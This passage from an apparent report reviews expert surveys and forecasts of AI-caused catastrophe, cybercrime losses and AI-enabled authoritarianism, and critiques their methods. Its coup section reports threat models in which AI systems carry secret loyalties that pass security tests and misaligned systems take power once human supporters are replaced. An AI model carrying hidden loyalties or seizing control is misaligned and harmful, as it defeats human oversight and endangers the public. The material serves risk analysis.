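Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. They didn't ask about the combined chance, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. MIT Sloan repeats this warning but also quotes Neil Thompson, another co-author, who finds it "incredibly worrisome" that so many areas have a 10% chance of catastrophe. The number of areas is less alarming if many of them overlap. But a 21% chance from one category would be alarming on its own if "catastrophe" always meant something like a million deaths.

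### Does the $100 billion threshold drive the results?

A loss of $100 billion also counts as a catastrophe. Treating that loss as equivalent to a million deaths values each life at $100,000, far below the figure US regulators use. The equivalence may also understate intangible harms. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

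Several comments suggest that financial losses mattered a lot. One expert wrote that AI financial scams already exceed the "catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". That figure isn't on the scale, but $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, so the expert apparently added up annual losses. On this reading, five years of ordinary fraud could count as a catastrophe without any single disastrous event. Comments on cyberattacks and false information use the same $20 billion figure, though the same person may have written all of them.

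Another expert criticised the financial threshold. If a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's income, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic on the scale, even if AI made society better off overall.

Most experts can't have thought that cyberattacks were already passing the threshold every year, because the average would then have been close to 100%, not 21%. But a minority who thought so could still have raised the average considerably. If one expert in ten gave a 100% chance and the others averaged about 12%, the average would be 21%.

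In a reader comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, not only AI. If they would barely change, experts may be associating AI with dangers that would exist anyway. This is especially plausible for cybercrime. Experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk, not how much AI would add to that harm, so their estimates could include money that criminals would have stolen anyway with older software.

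Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may have focused on financial harm because it is easy to quantify, and that small changes to the thresholds could move some risks above or below 10%. They argue that comparing such different risks requires a common scale, and that they adapted the best one they could find and tested it. They recommend a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale. A simpler improvement would be to ask experts for the chances of mass deaths and large financial losses separately, which would show how much of the 21% comes from financial harm.

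The answer also affects the study's main policy argument. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and Thompson makes a similar comparison with nuclear power and aviation. This argument is strong if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but much weaker if it is $100 billion of fraud spread over five years and many countries.

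### How overlapping categories divide misuse

An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The researchers chose their list of risks partly because its designers intended the categories not to overlap, but they accept that these two do in practice.

For the chances of catastrophe, the overlap creates a risk of double counting. Adding 21.0% and 21.5% would count the same biological attack twice.

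For the experts' greatest concerns, the overlap could instead split the votes. Of two people with the same fear of biological weapons, one might choose dangerous capabilities and the other weapons. Between 26.8% and 48.4% of the panel chose at least one of these categories, depending on how many chose both. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality also overlap, and their combined share is between 22.1% and 43.7%. A list with broader categories could therefore have produced a different leading concern.

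Some of the categories are very broad. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers both a lone hacker using an ordinary chatbot and a state building autonomous weapons. The disinformation category includes surveillance and censorship, and the fraud category ranges from plagiarism to blackmail and fake sexual images. As a result, the study has no separate figure for surveillance, and none for biological attacks to compare with the epidemic forecasts.

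Saeri and colleagues say that more detailed categories would have overburdened the panel. Experts already had to rate each risk in their field under two scenarios, along with the vulnerability and responsibility of different groups. The researchers suggest that later studies divide only the highest-priority risks into narrower categories.

### Do specialists exaggerate their own field?

The public sign-up form and the restriction of severity ratings to specialists could both have raised the results, but the evidence within the study is mixed. Environmental harm had the fewest specialists, 34, and was one of only five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations. Yet it was not among the whole panel's five greatest concerns, which is consistent with its specialists being unusually worried. But a small group of 48 gave low ratings to the risk of AI systems themselves being harmed, although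 many of them found that question confusing.

Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first among the whole panel's concerns. About 73 people chose this risk and 84 claimed expertise in it, so in principle every vote could have come from a specialist. The ranking alone therefore doesn't show that the concern extends well beyond specialists. The researchers have published their data, so others may be able to check whether non-specialists chose it as often as specialists did.

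Saeri and colleagues accept that their experts may be less accurate than skilled forecasters. As partial reassurance, they say their results are broadly within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, though the events differ. This is a loose standard, since a forecast of about 2% would be within an order of magnitude of 21%.

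## Mid-2026: forecasts of AI-caused disasters and cybercrime

The Delphi panel judged 24 broad risks on one scale of harm. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different group of experts about a few specific outcomes, including an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people and the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI.

The questions were part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute started in June 2025 and plans to run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as people policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. The institute sends a survey roughly every month and asks for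 written reasons as well as numerical forecasts. The first three surveys took the typical expert 44 minutes each.

LEAP's panel is permanent, so it can track how the same people's views change. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters updated the forecasts they had made nine months earlier of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9.

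LEAP also describes three scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. With rapid progress, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. A moderate scenario lies in between. For several questions in mid-2026, respondents gave one forecast assuming slow progress and another assuming rapid progress.

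### At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of this survey, LEAP's ninth. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters considered extinction from AI much less likely than experts did. Their higher figure here is consistent with that. Extinction has no precedent, but accidents and attacks that kill 50 people are common, and AI would have to cause only one, such as an airliner crash, in about 25 years. The financial threshold is much harder to reach, since $100 billion is nearly five times the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025, so most respondents were probably thinking of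 deaths.

Experts and superforecasters also gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035, but only on the assumption that one happens at all. If that means an event before the end of 2050, the experts' overall chance by 2031 is roughly:

62% × 25% = 15.5%

The same calculation gives 31% by 2035. For superforecasters, it gives 17.5% and 35%. These figures are approximate, but quoting "one in four by 2031" without the condition would overstate the experts' forecast by more than half.

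The 62% covers accidents as well as misuse. The causes that respondents mentioned most were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. Cyberattacks are normally misuse, but infrastructure errors and transport accidents are not. Harm from military systems could be either, since a state might kill people on purpose with an autonomous weapon or hit the wrong building by mistake. The institute does not divide the 62% among these causes, so the chance of a disaster through misuse could be well below 62%.

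### A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

LEAP defines a global catastrophe far more strictly, as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. The table shows the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe. The forecasts without a scenario come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

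| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The middle row depends on how likely respondents thought rapid progress was. A respondent who gave all three figures for 2030 can't have put the chance of rapid progress above about 24%, because 24% of 1% plus 76% of 0.08% is already 0.3%. If that respondent now expects rapid progress, their overall forecast should move towards 1%, even if they have learned nothing new about the dangers.

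Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective rules. The median expert on the panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released them.

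Experts also forecast catastrophes from any cause. The median expert attributed about two thirds of this century's total risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers unrelated to AI would remain substantial.

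In September 2026, the institute began publishing forecasts by AI models of similar events. The median forecast of four leading models was 0.47% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, all higher than the experts' forecasts. For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). In July, an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, which is a reason to take such forecasts seriously. But the forecasting skill of both may not extend to unprecedented disasters.

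### Why the gap is not simply the effect of faster AI

The experts' forecasts for 2030 are about twelve times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, and those for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high. Speeding up AI would not necessarily multiply the risk by those amounts, because a world with rapid progress probably differs from a slower one in other ways too. As the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, if a bad economy leads voters to choose the Democrats, a Democratic victory will predict a bad economy without having caused it.

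Rivalry between states could have a similar effect on the LEAP forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 8% during an arms race and 1% otherwise, however fast AI improves. Suppose also that an arms race is 60% likely in the rapid world and 10% likely in the slow one:

Rapid: 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 1% = 5.2%

Slow: 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.7%

The risk is three times as high in the rapid world even though speed itself makes no difference. The bias could also make speed look less dangerous than it is. An early disaster might lead governments to restrict AI, which would slow progress, and such cases would raise the forecast for the slow world.

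Speed probably causes some of the gap, since respondents argued that faster progress would leave less time to adapt. The institute claims only that its scenarios "partially identify" the added risk. It could isolate the effect of speed by asking about more specific scenarios, such as rapid progress with and without an arms race, but covering every combination of ten yes-or-no factors would take 1,024 forecasts. According to Alexander, AI forecasters could produce that many cheaply, but researchers don't yet know how reliable they would be. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same position after changing one thing.

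### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The scenarios had drawn criticism as soon as the institute published its first results in November 2025. In the first survey, respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute reported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

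Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden would win 55% of the vote, for example, did not mean that Biden had a 55% chance of winning. The difference can be large. Suppose a respondent thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. That person's best estimate of the vote is:

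0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%

The institute would then have reported a probability almost twice as high as this respondent's own. By early December 2025, it had corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Some respondents may have misread the question the same way the institute did, so it's unclear what the 23% measures.

Bouchard's other main objection was that the slowest option already included a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that matched their view, and the label "slow" may have led others to treat that much progress as a minimum. Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's designers, replied that people who expected less progress could still choose the slow scenario as the best match, and that some respondents thought it had already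 arrived. Still, leaving out stagnation was a gap, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a halt in progress among four scenarios it considers plausible for 2030.

Events since then have made the objection less important. In May 2026, the testing organisation METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a person about three hours, with 80% success. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of all eight-hour programming jobs, and that was probably not far off. By the time of the ninth survey, the scenario therefore described almost no further progress in software, though the same was not true of robotics.

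LEAP's early forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a score of 94% by September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and OpenAI published a solution to one, found by AI agents, in September 2026. But Todd, a panel member, notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. Harm also depends on how people use AI and how others respond, so a panel that underestimates AI's abilities may still be right about how much harm AI causes.

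The error about votes does not affect the ninth survey's catastrophe forecasts, because respondents only had to assume a scenario, without predicting how anyone would vote. But each scenario combines many abilities, so the forecasts don't show whether respondents were worried about better hacking, better biology or something else.

### Cybercrime losses by 2031

LEAP's cybercrime forecasts will be easier to check because the FBI publishes total reported losses every year. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) gives the 2025 total as $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The table compares the median expert's forecasts with the totals that would result if losses kept growing at 26% a year.

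| Assumption | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Growth of 26% a year | $26 billion | $42 billion | $84 billion |

Forecast losses for 2031 are 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Yet even the rapid-progress forecast implies average growth of about 22% a year from 2025, compared with almost 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. Experts may have expected growth to slow as the total gets larger, or defences to improve. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that financial institutions are investing more in AI to fight fraud. If progress is rapid, experts see a one-in-four chance that losses will be at least $93 billion in 2031.

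The two forecasts for 2026 already differ by $6 billion, even though the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and about five months of 2026 had passed when the survey ran. Respondents may have taken rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI would already be helping criminals much more in 2026, or they may have raised every number without thinking much about the date.

Many respondents expected deception to drive the losses, through deepfakes, automated victim selection and personalised messages. Those with high forecasts argued that AI favours attackers because defenders depend on old computer systems and on people who make mistakes. The emphasis on deception fits the FBI's figures, in which fraud accounted for 85% of reported losses in 2025. Losses reported by Americans over 60 rose by 37% to about $7.7 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion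 in 2025*.

AI is also good at finding flaws in software, but the FBI's total consists mainly of losses from fraud, and a criminal doesn't need a software flaw to persuade someone to transfer their savings. Even if attacks on software had doubled the losses outside fraud, the total for 2025 would have risen by only about $3 billion. A disastrous attack on a power grid might also barely affect the total, because victims would have to report the damage as a crime loss. LEAP's cybercrime question is therefore mainly about fraud and is a poor measure of the risk from cyberattacks that respondents feared might kill 50 people.

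Direct evidence of AI's role is still limited. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI. According to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), it counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of all reported losses. SecureWorld considers the figure a minimum, and many victims probably can't tell whether a message or voice came from AI. The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, but this may be because criminals use AI mostly in the kinds of fraud that already had the largest average losses.

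The experts' two forecasts for 2031 differ by $24 billion, about 27 times the losses that the FBI linked to AI in 2025. For AI to account for that difference, its contribution must grow very quickly or already be much larger than the complaints show. Changes in reporting could also distort the result. The number of complaints rose by 17% in 2025 and the average loss by 7%, so most of the increase in total losses came from more people reporting them. The figures don't show whether there were more victims or victims had become more likely to contact the FBI.

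### Why the Delphi study's figures are so much higher

The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone between late 2025 and late 2030. LEAP's experts gave about a 15.5% chance of an AI-driven event of any kind by 2031, even though 50 deaths would be enough to qualify. A single event with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage would meet both definitions, so either the Delphi figure looks too high or LEAP's looks too low. LEAP's median for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 is 0.3%, about one seventieth of the Delphi figure, but such an event would have to kill over 800 times as many people as one with a million deaths.

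The two studies define harm differently. The Delphi experts rated the harm from each risk over five years, and some apparently added up many small losses, although Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes the study's catastrophic outcome as an event. At the 2025 level, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would total $104 billion over five years. An expert who blamed all of it on AI would consider a catastrophe almost certain, while one who included only the losses the FBI linked to AI would count $4.5 billion. The Delphi scale also included intangible harms, such as a worldwide breakdown of trust, which LEAP's question does not cover.

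Financial losses also qualify as a catastrophe much more easily in the Delphi study. Its scale implies $100,000 per death, while LEAP's harm question pairs $100 billion with 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death. The institute's AI forecasts use a more conventional ratio of $2.2 million per death, equating $220 billion with 100,000 deaths.

Part of the gap arises because Saeri and colleagues report means and LEAP reports medians. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean probabilities of extinction or a similar disaster were about two to three times the medians. If the Delphi answers were equally skewed, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of roughly 7% to 11%, which is below LEAP's 15.5% but far above 0.3%. The Delphi researchers had a good reason to use means, because their experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm and medians might not have added up to 100. Murphy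 and colleagues use means for the same reason when LEAP's panellists divide 100% among scenarios.

Asking experts to divide points among levels may have raised the estimates. An expert with no idea what to expect could give each level 20 points, which would put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Others may have given the top level a few points for every risk because zero seemed too confident. This would help explain why all 24 risks stayed above 5% even with mitigations. LEAP instead asked respondents directly for the chance of a defined event.

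The respondents differ too. The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, while the institute that runs LEAP chose prominent people from several professions. Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, which suggests that profession matters little. But people who have chosen to work on AI risk may forecast differently from all four groups.

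The definitions and the point scale seem to be the most important explanations, because they could raise the estimates even if both panels held the same beliefs. LEAP's forecasts are therefore the better guide to the chance of mass deaths. The Delphi results are more useful for comparing risks, though less so when one risk causes mostly financial losses and the other mostly deaths. The institute could test these explanations by giving half of LEAP's panel the Delphi scale and asking the other half directly about the same harm.

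## 2025 and 2026: authoritarian control and concentrated power

The loss of political freedom is harder to measure than deaths or financial losses, and surveys often combine three forms of it. An authoritarian ruler may use AI to control the population, a democracy may turn authoritarian, or a small group or company may gain power that nobody can check. Each can happen without the others. China could perfect its surveillance while every democracy survives, and a company could come to dominate a government that still holds free elections.

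### What each survey item measures

| Development | Closest survey item | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian rulers use AI on their own populations | Scenario in the 2023 AI Impacts survey | 73% of AI researchers had substantial or extreme concern |
| Democracies turn authoritarian | LEAP question from mid-2026 | Roughly 25% chance of at least four authoritarian states among the ten largest economies in 2040, if AI progress is rapid |
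| A small group or company gains unchecked power | "Power centralization" in the Delphi study | 18.0% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 |

The Delphi item is a poor match for its row, and its 18.0% is not the chance of an AI-enabled dictatorship. The item is called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which MIT defines as a concentration of power and resources, especially among the owners of powerful AI systems, that makes society less equal. A company that grows very rich by legal means would fit this definition. A police state that tracks dissidents fits better under the study's disinformation item, which also covers surveillance. One panellist called power centralisation stubborn because AI developers are "often best positioned to capture its benefits", a concern more about profits than dictatorship.

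The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, distinguished more clearly between democratic decline and corporate power in its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*. It asked where instability is most likely if institutions fail to keep up with AI. Respondents could choose democratic backsliding through surveillance or disinformation, AI firms' capture of their regulators, courts that cannot handle AI-related harms, or disruption of the labour market. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, list backsliding, regulatory capture and job losses as top concerns. Those are three of the four named options, so the list shows little about which one worried respondents most.

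The survey ran from April to June 2026 and received 362 responses, mostly from North America. Nearly 70% of respondents thought frontier AI labs would gain more leverage from AI than any other nonstate actor. The alternatives were armed groups, criminal networks and civil society, so this result doesn't show that respondents expected labs to overpower governments. In a separate question comparing nonstate actors with states, 75% expected the nonstate actors to gain leverage, according to Brandt and Segal in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. But gaining leverage does not mean having unchecked power. In June 2026, the US government could still cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models with a single directive.

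### The forecast for 2040

LEAP asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, will classify as authoritarian in 2040. The EIU now classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both expect the number of countries to stay about the same. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Because forecasters are estimating a number of countries, they can expect no change and still give a substantial probability to a much worse outcome.

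If China and Russia stay authoritarian and the ten countries stay the same, a total of four means that two of the eight democracies have fallen. The experts' two probabilities fit a simple model in which each democracy has an independent 12% chance of becoming authoritarian. The chance that at least two do so is then:

1 − 0.88⁸ − 8 × 0.12 × 0.88⁷ = 25%

If each of the eight countries independently has a 12% chance of doing so, the chance that at least three do is 6%, close to the experts' 5%. The 12% figure is only a rough guide to the risk implied by the forecast, because some of the countries are more vulnerable than others, and their risks are related if the same technology threatens them all.

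That is a high figure by recent standards. EIU scores 167 countries and territories from 0 to 10 on their elections, government, civil liberties, political participation and political culture. It divides them into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes, the last of which score 4 or less. The United States lost 0.2 points in 2025 and dropped from 28th to 34th place. If it lost as much every year until 2040, its score would fall from about 7.65 to 4.65, which would make it a hybrid regime, not an authoritarian one. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a much smaller decline. In October 2025, the site's *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021) showed a related forecast by 55 people that put the US score at 7.08 in 2040.

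Countries also rarely change category. Democracy Without Borders reports that seven did in 2025. Five of them became more democratic, and only Angola became authoritarian. Experts who give a 25% chance of two large democracies falling must therefore expect rapid AI progress to change politics far more than anything has in recent years.

The choice of index matters too. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) reports that democracy stabilised after eight years of decline, with the United States as a "glaring exception". The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, describes the democratic gains since 1978 as "eradicated". V-Dem has classified India as an electoral autocracy since 2021. Under V-Dem's index, the current count would be three, one short of four.

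LEAP's question leaves out much of what people fear. The count would not change if China's government used AI to become far more repressive, or if a full democracy declined into a hybrid regime. It would also include a democracy that collapsed for reasons unrelated to AI. As with LEAP's catastrophe forecasts, faster AI progress may explain only part of the gap between the general forecast and the rapid-progress forecast.

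Experts who gave higher estimates argued that rapid AI progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought it would widen the range of possible political outcomes, mostly in an undemocratic direction.

### Does cheaper surveillance prevent protest?

Surveillance used to require a lot of labour. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees to watch 16 million people, and officers had to listen to calls and read letters themselves. AI can do much of this work. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that states already use several common abilities of language models for surveillance, such as classifying text, judging the mood of a message and mapping who knows whom. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, for example, reportedly links identity cards to physical characteristics and continuously checks for behaviour that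 officials regard as a sign of instability.

The best evidence that such technology works comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an economic study of face recognition in China. It combines data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. The study first found that when unrest in a prefecture (an area smaller than a province) rose by one standard deviation, local police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

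Whether the purchases reduce protest is harder to determine. Police buy the most AI where people protest the most, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead used rain, thunder and similar weather conditions, which affect whether a protest takes place but which the police can't control. If face recognition deters protesters, weather that favours protest should lead to less unrest where the police already have more of the technology than where they have less.

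When past police purchases of AI were one standard deviation higher, the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests was about a quarter smaller. The effect was about half as large where the police had bought both face recognition and high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other government departments did not have a significant effect, which suggests that the reduction came from police use rather than a general advantage of well-run, modern local governments.

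This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most claims about AI and repression, but it has weaknesses. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so prefectures with more police AI may also have had harsher policing of other kinds. The main estimate was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in only two of the four versions that Beraja and colleagues report. They also caution that their results don't show that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

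That caution matters because governments, including East Germany's with its secret police, repressed people long before AI. EIU found authoritarian states extremely stable over the 19 years of its index, most of which came before modern AI. A government that can already suppress nearly all opposition has less to gain from better tools. Cheaper surveillance could matter more to governments that lack the staff or money for a large secret police.

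At least 11 African governments have spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance systems that use AI, according to Global Issues' *AI* (2026), an interview with Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited a report on these systems. Governments present them as a way to fight crime, but Wakabi says that there is no independent evidence they are effective and that officials use them to monitor activists and track protesters. People who believe the cameras can identify them may stay away from protests even if the software often fails.

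Democracies use similar systems. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, including licence plate readers in the United States, face recognition vans in Britain, and police systems in China and Russia. They found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations, and had expected much larger differences between types of government. The features included central databases that police could put to new uses, gaps in regulation, and staff who ignored the rules for human oversight.

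The comparison shows that a democratic government could misuse tools it already has, but not how likely this is, because Sania and colleagues chose six systems with good public documentation and did not measure their political effects. In a democracy, courts, newspapers and opposition parties can expose abuses, and voters can remove the people responsible.

Citizens may also benefit from AI, which can help them search leaked documents, translate foreign news or organise with fewer people. Protesters are also changing their tactics to avoid identification. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, considers whether these tactics will become an effective alternative to mass protest or surveillance will give the state a lasting advantage. The state starts ahead because it owns many of the cameras and databases and commands the police.

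### When rulers no longer need people to cooperate

Surveillance helps a ruler find opponents, but somebody still has to arrest them. *AI-enabled coups*, a report that the research group Forethought published in April 2025, is about what happens if rulers no longer need people to do this. Its summary starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out their decisions.

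The people a leader relies on to fight, plan and administer can refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do this work better than people, a leader could replace anyone who might disobey, and would need few human supporters.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers this possible even in established democracies. The report focuses on future systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, strategic planning and hacking. It describes three dangers:

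- A head of state or general could openly make AI systems loyal to one person instead of to the law.
- The leader of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, for example in military robots that pass every security test.
- A few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) summarises three routes to power that Davidson, who worked on the report, described in an interview. Plotters could turn an existing army against its government, a private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Under LEAP's question, the third route would probably count as a democracy turning authoritarian, but a company holding the real power behind an elected government might not.

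The concern about AI replacing soldiers also applies to workers. 80,000 Hours describes Davidson's argument that democracy flourished partly because industrial countries needed educated and empowered citizens to stay competitive, and that AI could reverse this. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, an early attempt to score countries' vulnerability, adds that a state whose machines replace its workers would depend less on income tax. Citizens have less bargaining power when they don't fund the government and can't hurt it by striking.

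The strength of this argument depends largely on how completely AI replaces people. So far, it has changed which people the police need. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying face recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks, where they can still refuse to pass on a name. The argument becomes strong only when AI can also do the physical work of soldiers and police, which is far beyond what LEAP's slow scenario describes for 2030.

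Another obstacle is that a plotter who replaces all human supporters with AI systems must trust those systems, because nobody is left to control them if they disobey. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argued that an attempted coup would therefore make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power. That risk might discourage a careful plotter, but it wouldn't make an attempt safer for anyone else.

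Rivals could also stop a coup if they had equally good AI. Among CFR's respondents, 46% expect that only two or three actors will be able to build the most advanced systems by 2035, while 54% expect that dozens will. If dozens can, exclusive access will be hard to keep. But even then, a government could have the only AI-controlled army in its own country.

Publishing the weights of advanced models is one way to spread access. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, credits open models with preventing the concentration of power but warns that society would need stronger defences against their misuse. The safeguards in the 2025 epidemic forecasts included keeping weights private to restrict access. People worried about a biological attack could therefore disagree with people worried about a coup over whether to publish weights.

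Governments and companies could reduce the danger more directly, for instance by requiring several people to approve important instructions to military AI. But only 5% of CFR's respondents expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep pace with AI by 2035.

### Could an AI-supported regime last?

An early advantage may help a regime gain further ones. Beraja and colleagues studied Chinese companies that won face recognition contracts from police in areas with recent unrest. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 49%. Many of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Contracts driven by the government's fear of protest thus helped fund better technology, which the government could then buy.

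This finding supports the argument that repression and innovation can strengthen each other, but it doesn't show that they make a regime permanent. The Soviet Union, for example, collapsed despite having excellent rocket engineers.

More than half of the episodes in which countries became less democratic between 1900 and 2023 soon led to a return towards democracy, according to Wikipedia's *Democratic backsliding*. The United States has shown recent signs of such a recovery. Bright Line Watch surveyed 568 political scientists in July 2026 for *A Partial Democratic Rebound* (2026). They saw a partial improvement since the low points of Donald Trump's second term, although serious concerns remained.

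Foreign rivals and economic failure can also weaken a regime, even one that controls its people. In one scenario for 2040 from ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, technology helps democracies prosper while harsh repression, slow growth and ageing populations undermine the governments of China and Russia. ODNI does not give the scenario a probability.

The disagreement is about whether these precedents will still apply. Many past recoveries depended on crowds, strikes, or officials who changed sides. The historical record is a good reason to expect that many AI-supported regimes will fall if rulers still need people to govern. It is much less useful if AI replaces those people, because no past dictator could govern without them. Nobody has yet built AI systems that could replace them, so the case for permanent control rests on reasoning about future technology.

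### Why there are so few probabilities

Forecasters have produced many more probabilities for AI-assisted epidemics than for AI-assisted tyranny, partly because an epidemic is easier to define. Williams and colleagues could ask about 100,000 deaths in a given year. Power has no similar unit, and democracy usually declines through many small steps, so forecasters need an index to determine when a country has stopped being a democracy. Two respected indexes, from EIU and V-Dem, disagree about whether India is still one.

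AI's contribution to democratic decline is also hard to measure. Investigators can sometimes trace an outbreak to a laboratory and might find an attacker's conversations with a chatbot, but a democracy may decline because of a recession, a popular leader, a weak opposition and disinformation all at once. EIU dates the recent deterioration in the United States to Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and no test could separate AI's effect from the effects of everything else that happened afterwards.

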